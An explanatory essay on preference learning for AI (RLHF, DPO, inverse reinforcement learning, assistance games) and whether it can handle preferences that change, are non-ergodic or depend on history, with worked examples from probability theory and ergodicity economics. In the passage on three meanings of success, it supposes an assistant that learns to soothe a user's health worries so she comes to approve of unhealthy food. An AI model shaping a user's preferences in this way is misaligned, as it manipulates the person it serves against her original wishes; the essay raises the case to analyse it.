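# Can AI systems learn human values if preferences are non-ergodic and path-dependent?

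## How AI systems learn preferences, and what it would mean to succeed

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices, comparisons or behaviour. Developers use it to train chatbots, recommender systems and robots, because nobody can write down in full what makes an answer good or an action helpful. Researchers call it value learning when they intend the result to serve as an AI system's goal. The usual methods fit a single scoring function to data from many people, collected over one period. This may not suit human preferences, which change over time and can be path-dependent, meaning that the preferences a person ends up with depend on what happened along the way. Preferences may also be non-ergodic, in which case an average over many people on one day need not match one person's average over many years.

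*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a user whose preferences change. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food. Both requests are clear, but the assistant cannot honour both. A record of every meal she has ordered would not show which request the assistant should obey.

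### Preferences, rewards and policies

Researchers often use "value", "goal" and "preference" interchangeably. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, suggest a way to separate them. Values are general and abstract, goals are what those values amount to in a particular situation, and preferences are priorities among options, shaped by both. Health is one of Alice's values, lower blood pressure might be a goal, and wanting soup more than a burger tonight is a preference. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that "value" in reinforcement learning means a numerical estimate of future reward and has nothing to do with ethics.

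A reward function represents preferences by giving each outcome or action a numerical score. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Both terms are used with the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

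Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the actions are to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat learns by trial and error a sensible policy of heating the room when it is cold. The temperature goes up and down, but the target stays at 70°F. This fixed reward would not account for a household that slowly came to like cooler rooms.

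### From comparisons to scores

For a thermostat, an engineer can write the reward function by hand. For a chatbot, developers have to learn it from people, and they usually do so by showing someone two answers and asking which is better. Most people find that easier than writing a good answer themselves. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from the 1950s, converts such comparisons into scores. It assumes that each option has a hidden score r, and that the probability of someone choosing A over B is

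P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and we would expect people to choose A in roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap matters. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

Developers know the choices but not the scores, so they train a neural network, the reward model, to assign scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. It is about 0.31 if the chosen answer's score is 1 point above the rejected one's, and about 1.31 if it is 1 point below. Training reduces the penalty by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

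A result of 73 per cent for A could mean that 73 people in 100 always prefer A and the other 27 always prefer B, or that each person picks A about 73 per cent of the time. One comparison from each person cannot distinguish these cases, but they lead to very different predictions of what one person will choose over the coming year.

### Four ways of learning what people want

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on a reward model. Paul Christiano and colleagues established the approach in 2017 with software agents that played Atari games. People compared clips of play, a network learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to do what the network scored highly. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published InstructGPT, the version that chatbots went on to follow. Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first trained a language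 model on some 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. They then collected human comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model to them. Finally, the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limited the damage when the reward model was wrong. In this standard set-up, each interaction ends after one answer and the next prompt comes from a fixed list, so the system's answers can't affect what anyone asks or wants afterwards.

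Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. Algebra gives the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty for straying from the starting model, and rearranging that solution expresses the reward in terms of the policy. The reward for an answer is then β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the answer's probability under the trained model, π_ref is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers can fit the language model directly to the comparisons. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied score gap is about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53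 per cent chance of the choice that the person made. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model, though an implicit one.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem an early formal treatment in 2000. If Alice walks past two burger bars to reach a salad counter, an IRL system infers that the salad is worth the walk to her. People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers also need a model of their errors. The most common one, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where utility is a score for how much the person likes the outcome. β measures how reliably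 people pick what they like best. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they approach perfect choice. With two options, the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap in expected utility multiplied by β.

An assistance game models a person and a machine as two players working for the same reward, the person's, which only the person knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The machine starts by assigning probabilities to possible reward functions and revises those probabilities as it observes what the person does. Because acting on a wrong guess can do harm, the machine's best policy may be to ask or wait. The person, in turn, has a reason to act in ways that make the reward easier to infer. In the basic version, the reward function does not change over time. McKinlay and colleagues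 reviewed 172 articles and found the 2016 paper prominent throughout them.

Current practice combines human comparisons with other training signals. In the November 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert treats RLHF as one component of "post-training", the work that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Tülu 3, a fully documented open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with answers that software can check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) adapts that recipe, with DPO as the preference stage. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer option in which a language model grades each answer against a written list of criteria.

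Much of the preference data no longer comes directly from people. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and similar methods consist of one AI model's judgments of other models' answers, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest commercial systems. Human judgments also have limits. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the InstructGPT labellers were a narrow group who worked almost entirely in English.

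### What the field means by "values"

All of these preference methods produce a score, or a policy with a score implicit in it, but that score may not capture anyone's values. According to a research brief from IEAI (2026), the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption that behaviour in line with human preferences is also in line with human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption, arguing that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a list of preferences omits much of what produced them.

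For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. They classed 53 per cent as treating values as static.

The last figure is less reliable than the others, because pairs of annotators agreed on the static-or-dynamic question only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent on utility maximisation. Chance-corrected agreement on the static-or-dynamic question was 0.13, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The sample also leans towards RLHF, since Smart and colleagues drew it from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited four well-known works, most of them about learning from human feedback.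 We would therefore expect a high rate of utility maximisation. The finding about missing definitions has independent support from McKinlay and colleagues, who searched the literature up to November 2023 by a different route and also found definitions missing or in conflict.

### Three meanings of success

People agree so little on the target that it is easy to claim success for a system that has achieved only part of what they hoped for. In Alice's case, "learning her preferences" could mean three different things.

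One kind of success is accurate prediction. A good predictor might forecast on Monday that Alice will ask for a burger on Friday. Developers can measure this success by checking the system's forecasts against choices it has not yet seen. But the forecast doesn't determine whether the assistant should grant Alice's request. She may have asked the assistant to refuse because she also predicted she would ask for the burger.

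Another is following preferences as they change, which requires the system to detect that Alice now wants something different and act on it. High average accuracy does not guarantee this. If 1,000 people give Alice's original instruction and 100 later change their minds, a model that assumes nobody does will be right about 90 per cent of them but wrong about all 100 who changed.

The remaining kind of success concerns authority, or which of Alice's preferences deserve to guide the assistant. Carroll and colleagues extend their example to show why the other two kinds don't settle this. Suppose developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her burgers and approves of what the assistant did. The assistant predicted her accurately and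 served the preferences she ended up with, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

Researchers commonly divide the alignment problem along similar lines. Technical alignment means getting a system to act on chosen values, and normative alignment means choosing those values. McKinlay and colleagues found much less work on the normative side. Prediction and following are mostly technical problems, and more or better data can help with both. Data on Alice's choices can inform a judgment about authority, but someone still has to make it.

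### Learning enough for a task, or everything a person cares about

How hard it is to learn preferences depends on how much the system needs to know. Narrow value learning aims to learn enough for one task. An assistant that orders tonight's dinner needs to know Alice's budget, allergies and tastes, and these must not change before the food arrives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider reward functions suitable roughly for narrow tasks like this, and for settings where people are willing to weigh the things they care about on a single scale.

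Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour that captures "what humans care about", for an AI system to maximise. He contrasts this with using IRL for imitation, which can at best match human performance, whereas a system with the right utility function could do better for people than they would do for themselves. To find out whether such a function can be learned even in principle, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and watch what they do.

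Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, objected that even this would not be enough. Different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so the simulations would yield many people's values rather than a single consistent function. Shah replied that one could start from the person as they are today and treat their past as part of them. He added that if different experiences do create a different person with different values, the problem applies to any framework in which an AI system maximises expected utility, not only to his proposal. To get round this, Dai suggested first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learning the full utility function only from lives of that kind. Starting from the present also does not determine which experiences a person will have next. Shah acknowledged that someone who hears only one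 of two convincing moral arguments may settle on different life goals depending on which one they hear.

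## What stationary, ergodic and path-dependent mean

In Shah's example, the person's life goals depend on which of two moral arguments they happen to hear, so their preferences are path-dependent. Other preferences change without depending on the path. A taste may come and go with the seasons, or everyone may drift towards the same taste as they grow older. Probability theory has exact terms for these differences.

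### Averages over people and averages over time

Suppose that each month Alice prefers either quiet evenings or lively ones. Let X_t be 1 if she prefers quiet in month t and 0 if she prefers lively, so that an average of X is a share of quiet. One complete course that her taste could take is a run of the process. A collection of runs can represent many people who follow the same rules, or many ways in which Alice's own life could go. If X_t(i) is the value for run i in month t, there are two averages to compare:

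ensemble average in month t = limit of [X_t(1) + X_t(2) + … + X_t(N)] / N as the number of runs N grows

time average of run i = limit of [X_1(i) + X_2(i) + … + X_T(i)] / T as the number of months T grows

A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change with time. *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes*, by the economists Hansen and Sargent, formally defines a process as stationary if, for any length ℓ, the joint probabilities of X_t, X_{t+1}, …, X_{t+ℓ} are the same for every t. Alice's preferences can be stationary even if she changes her mind often, as long as the probability of each pattern of changes stays the same.

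A process is ergodic if its time averages equal the ensemble average, whichever run we observe. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict and an asymptotic version of this definition. The strict version requires the time average to equal the ensemble average in every month. The asymptotic version requires only that the time average equal the value the ensemble average approaches in the long run. Both versions allow exceptions with probability zero, such as a fair coin landing heads forever.

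These two definitions compare averages of a single quantity, but the full mathematical definition covers every quantity we could compute from a run. Suppose half of all people change their taste every month and the other half once a year. Everyone prefers quiet half the time, so the shares agree, but the rate of change differs from person to person and the process is therefore not ergodic. Shalizi (2010), in *On an Example of Vienneau's*, states the general condition using invariant sets. A set of runs is invariant if deleting a run's first month never moves the run into or out of the set. One example is the set of runs in which quiet has a long-run share above 0.9. A process is ergodic if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1.

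In the same terms, path dependence means that events during a run can change its long-run outcome, such as its time average.

### Five models of one taste

Suppose that people who prefer quiet switch to lively with probability 0.1 each month, and those who prefer lively switch back with probability 0.2. In the long run the two flows balance, so the share q who prefer quiet satisfies 0.1q = 0.2(1 − q), which gives q = 2/3. If everyone starts out preferring quiet, the share falls to 90 per cent after one month, 83 per cent after two and 67.1 per cent after twelve. Each person also prefers quiet two thirds of the time in the long run, in spells that average ten months, separated by lively spells that average five. The process therefore passes the asymptotic test. If two thirds of people prefer quiet at the start, it is stationary from the first month and also passes the strict test.

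Now suppose change goes only one way. Everyone begins by preferring lively evenings, and each month a tenth of those who still do switch permanently to preferring quiet ones. Quiet is an absorbing state, meaning one that people cannot leave after entering it. After a year 28 per cent of people still prefer lively evenings, and after five years 0.2 per cent do. The change is irreversible and happens at a different time for each person, but everyone ends up preferring quiet. The economic historian David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, calls such a system "pre-destined". Everyone's time average is 1, whereas the ensemble average after a year is only 0.72, so the process fails the strict test. It passes the asymptotic test because the ensemble average also approaches 1.

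Whether a process counts as ergodic can depend on the definition, as an example from Baumann and colleagues shows. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point per time step. A direct route takes ten steps but leads through a crowd, where the robot has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed on each trip. A safe route takes twenty steps. The direct route earns about 89 points on an average trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing more. Baumann and colleagues present this process as non-ergodic, which it is by their strict definition. It is ergodic by their asymptotic definition, because the average over many robots also falls towards zero. After 1,000 trips, only about one robot in 23,000 survives. A process can therefore be asymptotically ergodic even when the current average across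 individuals is a poor guide to any one individual's future.

When a process has two absorbing states, where it ends can depend on the path it takes. Suppose Alice's taste has four levels: settled on lively, leaning lively, leaning quiet and settled on quiet. While she is leaning either way, she moves one level up or down each month with equal probability. Once settled, she never moves again. If she starts out leaning quiet, she has a 2/3 probability of settling on quiet, but this drops to 1/3 if her first move is towards lively. Among many people who start where she did, about two thirds settle on quiet and the rest on lively. The ensemble average therefore approaches 2/3, while each person's time average approaches either 1 or 0, so the process fails both tests.

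People might instead have fixed types. Each person draws a taste at birth, with a 2/3 chance of quiet, and keeps it for life. This process is stationary from the start, but it is not ergodic, because the ensemble average is 2/3 every month while each person's time average is either 1 or 0. Nothing that happens during a person's life affects their taste.

A seasonal taste changes during the year but is easy to predict. Suppose everyone prefers quiet from September to April and lively from May to August. Everyone's time average for quiet is 2/3. The ensemble average is 1 every January and 0 every July, so the process is not stationary. It also fails the asymptotic test, because the ensemble average never approaches a single value. Shalizi describes a broader class, the asymptotically mean-stationary processes, whose probabilities need to converge only when averaged over time. Seasonal taste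 belongs to this class. Over whole years, the ensemble average also averages 2/3, which matches everyone's time average.

| Model | Stationary? | Strictly ergodic? | Asymptotically ergodic? | Does the end depend on the path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly switching | Only if it starts at two thirds | Only if it starts at two thirds | Yes | No |
| One absorbing state | No | No | Yes | No |
| Two absorbing states | No | No | No | Yes |
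| Fixed types | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seasonal taste | No | No | Only after averaging over the year | No |

Under all three models (monthly switching, two absorbing states and fixed types), a survey taken after enough time would find that two thirds of people prefer quiet. Following the same people for a few years would reveal monthly switching, because their answers would keep changing. It would not distinguish absorbing states from fixed types if everyone had settled before the study began, because answers would stay the same under both models.

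### The Pólya urn

In the model with two absorbing states, people end up at one extreme or the other. The Pólya urn is a path-dependent process that can settle anywhere in between. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), Pólya meant it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. If red stands for a quiet evening and blue for a lively one, the urn becomes a model of habit, in which every quiet evening makes another more likely.

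The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the second draw is red with probability 2/3. If the first draw is blue, the second is red with probability 1/3. Overall, the second draw is red with probability 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, and every later draw is also red with probability 1/2. In a large population of urns, about half the draws in each round are red.

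Individual urns behave differently. The probability of drawing red, red, blue in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Red, blue, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and so does blue, red, red. In general, any particular sequence of n draws that contains k reds has probability

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) such sequences, so the total probability of getting k reds is 1/(n + 1) for every k. After 99 draws, each number of reds from 0 to 99 has a 1 per cent chance. As the draws continue, the share of red in each urn approaches its own limit, and Pemantle gives the theorem that this limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average share of red over all urns is exactly one half throughout, but only a tenth of urns have a limit within five percentage points of one half.

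The early draws have the most influence. The first draw moves the share of red from 50 per cent to 67 or 33 per cent. By the time the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The urn's contents are not stationary, because every urn starts half red and the shares then spread out. But the sequence of draws is stationary. The probability of a given run of draws depends only on how many reds it contains, not on their order, a property called exchangeability. Any stretch of draws therefore has the same probabilities whether it begins at the first draw or the thousandth. So the urn has stationary draws but a path-dependent outcome. It is not ergodic, because each urn's time average converges to its own limit rather than to one half.

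A small change to the rule removes the path dependence, at least in theory. Suppose that after each draw we add 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one ball of the other colour. Pemantle reports a theorem by David Freedman that the share of red then converges to one half in every run. But the first draw leaves the urn 99.8 per cent one colour, and a calculation of expected values shows that the expected distance from one half would take more than 10^150 draws to halve. If a person's habits followed this rule, with one draw each evening, their preferences would be ergodic in the limit, but their taste would still depend on their first evening throughout a long life of about 30,000 evenings.

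### What one person's record can reveal

As Shalizi explains, every stationary process is a mixture of processes that are each both stationary and ergodic. This result is called the ergodic decomposition theorem. Each run belongs to one of these components from the beginning and never moves to another. The fixed-type model has two components, people who always prefer quiet and people who always prefer lively. The urn has a component for every share of red between 0 and 1. Given that a run settles on the share p, its draws are independent and each is red with probability p, like tosses of a biased coin. De Finetti's theorem is this special case of the decomposition, for exchangeable sequences.

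Hansen and Sargent compare a coin with a brass tack. If we know that the coin is fair, we learn nothing about the next toss from past ones. We do not know how often the tack lands on its head, so we learn something about future tosses from each one. An urn-like person resembles the tack. If Alice has chosen 80 quiet evenings out of 100, the urn model gives an expected long-run share of 81/102, or about 0.79, and a 95 per cent probability that the share lies between roughly 0.71 and 0.87. A longer record would narrow this range. *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components*, a chapter of university lecture notes, includes the general result that if a stationary process has countably many components, a long enough record will identify the one it came from, with probability 1.

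Non-ergodicity therefore need not prevent a system from learning where one person's preferences are heading, provided that it learns from that person's own record. Learning from the pooled records of many such people raises other problems. Alice's record does not show the limits her preferences would have reached in other possible lives. Someone who saw only her 100 evenings could not tell that other urns settle at 0.2 or 0.5. Valadier, in *What Differentiates Stationary Stochastic Processes from Ergodic Ones*, notes that a process must be ergodic, and not just stationary, for one observed run to identify the probabilities of the whole process. Shalizi accepts that we cannot extrapolate from one component to the others without strong assumptions about how they are related, but adds "so what?", since we only ever have one history to explain. That is a fair response if the aim is to predict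 Alice's choices. It is less convincing if we want to know which of her possible preferences should count, because then we also need to consider the preferences she would have had in other lives.

De Finetti's theorem also implies that path dependence can be impossible to detect from records of choices, even those of millions of people. Suppose each member of a second population receives a share p at birth, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and then chooses a quiet evening with probability p every time, regardless of experience. Every possible record has the same probability in this population as it has under the urn, so the records can't show whether people's evenings formed their tastes or only expressed them.

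An experiment could show whether Alice is like the urn or had her long-run share of quiet evenings fixed at birth. Suppose that a friend arranges for her first evening to be quiet. If she is like the urn, her expected share rises from 1/2 to 2/3; otherwise it doesn't change. Likewise, an AI system that arranged some of her evenings could change what she ends up wanting only if she is like the urn.

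### David's and Page's accounts of path dependence

David defines path dependence in two ways. His negative definition is that processes yield path-dependent outcomes if they are non-ergodic and so cannot "shake free of their history". His positive definition is that a random process is path-dependent if its asymptotic distribution, meaning the long-run probabilities of its outcomes, evolves as a consequence of its own history. The urn and the model with two absorbing states satisfy both definitions. Fixed types satisfy only the negative one, because they are non-ergodic but never change. David treats a system that starts in one of its absorbing states as a trivial case. The case matters more for preferences, because it distinguishes a taste someone was born with from one they acquired.

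David was responding to the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who had associated path dependence with chaos, unpredictability and inefficient markets. He argues that none of these is part of the concept. Chaos is a property of deterministic systems in which tiny initial differences grow, whereas path dependence concerns random processes. Some path-dependent processes have predictable outcomes, and the outcomes need not be bad. David uses "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a region it cannot leave without an outside shock. That region may be as good as any other, or even the best available. By the same reasoning, evidence that Alice loves quiet evenings because of her history does not show that her taste is a mistake.

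Shalizi disagrees that ergodicity rules out path dependence. He has in mind the urn models that the economist Brian Arthur used to explain how one technology comes to dominate a market. Arthur's urns are mixtures of ergodic processes, so any single history is a run of an ergodic process. Shalizi and David disagree mostly about what "ergodic" should describe. David applies it to the whole set of possible histories, while Shalizi is talking about the one that took place.

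In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) calls a process outcome-dependent if the outcome in one period depends on past outcomes or on the date, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on past outcomes. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse. Under monthly switching, Alice's taste in June depends heavily on her taste in May, but her long-run share of quiet evenings depends on neither. Page's "Balancing Process" is an urn in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Every draw changes the odds of the next, but the share of each colour tends towards one half in every run. Evidence that people's past choices affect their next choice is therefore not enough to show that the effect lasts.

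A preference that strengthens with use isn't necessarily path-dependent. In Page's example of early cars, petrol, steam and electric cars all became more attractive as more people bought them. But petrol cars gained much more, partly because people could carry fuel to farms in a can, so he expects they would win almost every time if history ran again. Similarly, Alice's habit of quiet evenings might reinforce itself and still be the only habit she was ever likely to form.

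Page also separates processes by how much of the past matters. A process is state-dependent if a fixed, finite set of states contains everything relevant to the next outcome. It is "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path", if the set of past outcomes matters but not their order. Page reserves "path-dependent" for processes in which the order can also matter. The Pólya urn, which many writers use as their standard example of path dependence, is only phat-dependent by this definition, because three red draws and one blue leave the same balls in the urn whatever their order. David uses "path-dependent" in a sense closer to Page's equilibrium dependence.

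One of Page's other examples, the "Cascade", shows how order can matter. Suppose Alice chooses quiet or lively evenings with equal probability until she has had three of the same kind in a row, after which she always chooses that kind. If her first three evenings include two quiet ones and one lively one, their order determines whether she is more likely to settle on quiet or lively evenings. Her chance of settling on quiet ones is 5/7 if the order was lively, quiet, quiet; 4/7 if it was quiet, lively, quiet; and 3/7 if it was quiet, quiet, lively.

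### Putting history into the state

Path dependence might seem to be only a sign that the model is missing information. If Alice's past matters, we can restore the Markov property by including that past in the description of her present state, down to every evening she has spent and every argument she has heard. Page agrees that any history can be rewritten as a state in this way.

This reply works for seasonal taste. If we add the month to the state, there are twelve states, the rule for moving between them never changes, and each state eventually leads to every other. Page states the Ergodic Theorem for processes with a finite set of states, an unchanging rule and a route from any state to any other. Such a process has a single long-run distribution of outcomes. Here, quiet's share of that distribution is two thirds, whatever month we start in.

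For the Cascade, it does not. The state needs to contain only the kind of evening Alice last had and how many of that kind she has had in a row. The process then has the Markov property and a small, finite set of states. But three quiet evenings in a row and three lively ones are still absorbing states, so she cannot get from one to the other, and where she ends up still depends on which she reaches first. David makes the general point that an outcome can depend on the path even when the probabilities of moving between states do not. In the four-level model of Alice's taste, her next move depended only on her present level, yet where she ended up was path-dependent.

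The state of a Pólya urn is the number of balls of each colour. An urn with three red balls and two blue gives red with probability 0.6, however it reached that state, so it satisfies the Markov property. But the number of balls grows with every draw, so no state occurs twice. The set of states is infinite, the Ergodic Theorem does not apply, and each urn still settles on its own share of red balls. Baumann and colleagues find a similar result in a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's wealth. Adding wealth to the state restores the Markov property, but the distribution of wealth never becomes stationary.

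A richer state improves prediction. Someone who knows only the population average would give a red draw a probability of 50 per cent, while someone who knows that this urn holds nine red balls and three blue would say 75 per cent. This helps a system that has to guess what Alice will choose tonight, if it can observe enough of her history. But the Markov property concerns only the next step. Different runs can still have different time averages, and the property gives no reason to prefer the share Alice is approaching over others she might have reached from the same starting point.

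## What ergodicity economics shows about risk, and what it leaves open

The gamble that multiplies a player's wealth is the standard example in ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Peters and his colleagues argue that much of what economists call a person's taste for risk is a response to how their wealth grows. If they are right, a system that learns preferences from risky choices could misread those preferences even if they never change.

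### The coin gamble

A player stakes all her wealth on a fair coin toss. Heads increases it by 50 per cent and tails reduces it by 40 per cent. If she starts with $100, she will have either $150 or $60 after one toss, an average of $105. Peters and Adamou (2026) point out in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that someone who looks only at expected value will always accept this gamble, because expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round.

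After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. They average $110.25, in line with 5 per cent growth a round, but three players in four have lost money. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The square root of 0.9 is about 0.95, so a player with equal numbers of heads and tails loses about 5 per cent a round. Over many rounds the shares of heads and tails approach one half, so almost everyone's wealth shrinks at about that rate. After 100 rounds the expected value is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents and only 14 per cent of players are ahead. After 1,000 rounds roughly one player in 7,000 is ahead. The expected value keeps growing because the few winners gain so much.

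The changes in wealth are therefore non-ergodic, but the changes in its logarithm are ergodic. Each toss adds 0.405 to the logarithm or subtracts 0.511, however rich the player is, so the ensemble average and the time average of these changes are both −0.053 a round. Peters and Adamou call a function of wealth with this property an ergodicity transformation. The right function depends on the gamble. If the coin added $50 or removed $40, whatever the player's wealth, no transformation would be needed, because both averages of the change in wealth would be $5 a round.

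### Staking a quarter

Now suppose the player can stake a fraction F of her wealth each round and keep the rest safe. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F, so one of each multiplies it by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F².

The slope of this expression is 0.1 − 0.4F, which is zero when F is 0.25. Staking a quarter of her wealth therefore gives the fastest long-run growth, about 0.6 per cent a round. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, prove the same result by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Her expected wealth, by contrast, always rises with the stake.

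| Share of wealth staked | Growth of expected value per round | Growth for the median player per round | Chance of being ahead after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 0.6% | 0.5% | 82% |
| One quarter | 1.25% | 0.6% | 69% |
| One half | 2.5% | 0% | 46% |
| Everything | 5% | −5% | 14% |

Gamblers and investors know this rule as the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. Kelly considered repeated bets in which the player either doubles the stake or loses it. If the chance of winning is p, the best stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of the player's wealth, which is 10 per cent when the chance of winning is 55 per cent. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, describe the Kelly criterion as a restricted version of growth maximisation, which also covers gambles whose gains and losses do not scale with wealth.

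Expected utility theory leads to the same stake by a different argument. Since the eighteenth century its proponents have assumed that people assign a utility to each level of wealth and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. A common family of utility functions is

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), with u(x) = ln x when η = 1,

where x is wealth and η measures risk aversion. Someone with η = 0 cares only about expected wealth and stakes everything on the coin. Someone with η = 1 has logarithmic utility and stakes a quarter, and someone with η = 2 stakes about an eighth.

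Maximising logarithmic utility and maximising long-run growth are thus the same calculation in this gamble. Peters and Adamou prove more generally that expected utility theory and growth maximisation agree whenever the utility function is the gamble's ergodicity transformation. The two theories differ on where η comes from. Expected utility theory, as usually read, treats η as a trait of the person, so it should be the same everywhere. A person who maximises growth should instead show an η of 0 when gains and losses are fixed sums (additive dynamics) and 1 when they are proportional to wealth (multiplicative dynamics).

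### The Copenhagen experiment and its successors

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested these predictions on 18 people in Copenhagen over two days. Each day, participants received 1,000 kroner, about $155, and learned what nine images did by watching them change their wealth. On one day each image added or removed a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied wealth by a fixed factor. Bonna's *Experiments in ergodicity* lists sums from −428 to +428 kroner and factors from 0.45 to 2.23. Participants then made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each with an even chance of producing either of two images.

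The estimates of η were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, close to the predicted 0 and 1. Every participant's pair of estimates was nearer to the growth-maximising prediction than to any constant η. A simpler test, based on the 25 of 312 choices where linear and logarithmic utility favour different options, gave weaker support. Participants took the logarithmic option 72 per cent of the time under multiplicative dynamics, as predicted, but they also took it 49 per cent of the time under additive dynamics, where a growth maximiser would have avoided it.

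Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticised the design in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. Participants did not see the outcomes of their gambles. At the end of each day, the experimenters applied ten randomly chosen outcomes to each participant's wealth and kept the final sum between 0 and 4,000 kroner, so neither game was purely additive or purely multiplicative. People also find compound growth hard to estimate and tend to avoid gambles whose odds are unclear to them, which alone could make them more cautious on the multiplicative day.

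A larger replication by Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, appeared in July 2026. The researchers registered their design and analysis in advance and tried to remove these weaknesses. Participants could see their wealth throughout, every choice changed it immediately, and their payment was proportional to their final wealth. The researchers recruited 68 people and analysed 58, excluding eight who had not learned the images well enough and two who did not meet the entry conditions. Each person made 160 choices per setting and had 2.2 seconds for each.

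The group estimate of η was 0.10 under additive dynamics, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.08 to 0.27, and 1.06 under multiplicative dynamics, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.46. All 58 people had a higher estimate under multiplicative dynamics. Both sessions took place in a single visit, with a break of at least ten minutes between them. People who were more cautious than average in one setting tended to be so in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

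The result that all 58 people moved in the same direction is weaker than it looks, because the statistical model pulled each person's estimate towards the group's. The participants were mostly young residents of Copenhagen who could not lose their own money. Peters and Oliver Hulme, who also worked on the first experiment, co-wrote the paper, so a replication by sceptics would be useful. Even so, two experiments with different procedures have produced nearly the same pair of numbers, and the second is much harder to explain by participants guessing at hidden outcomes.

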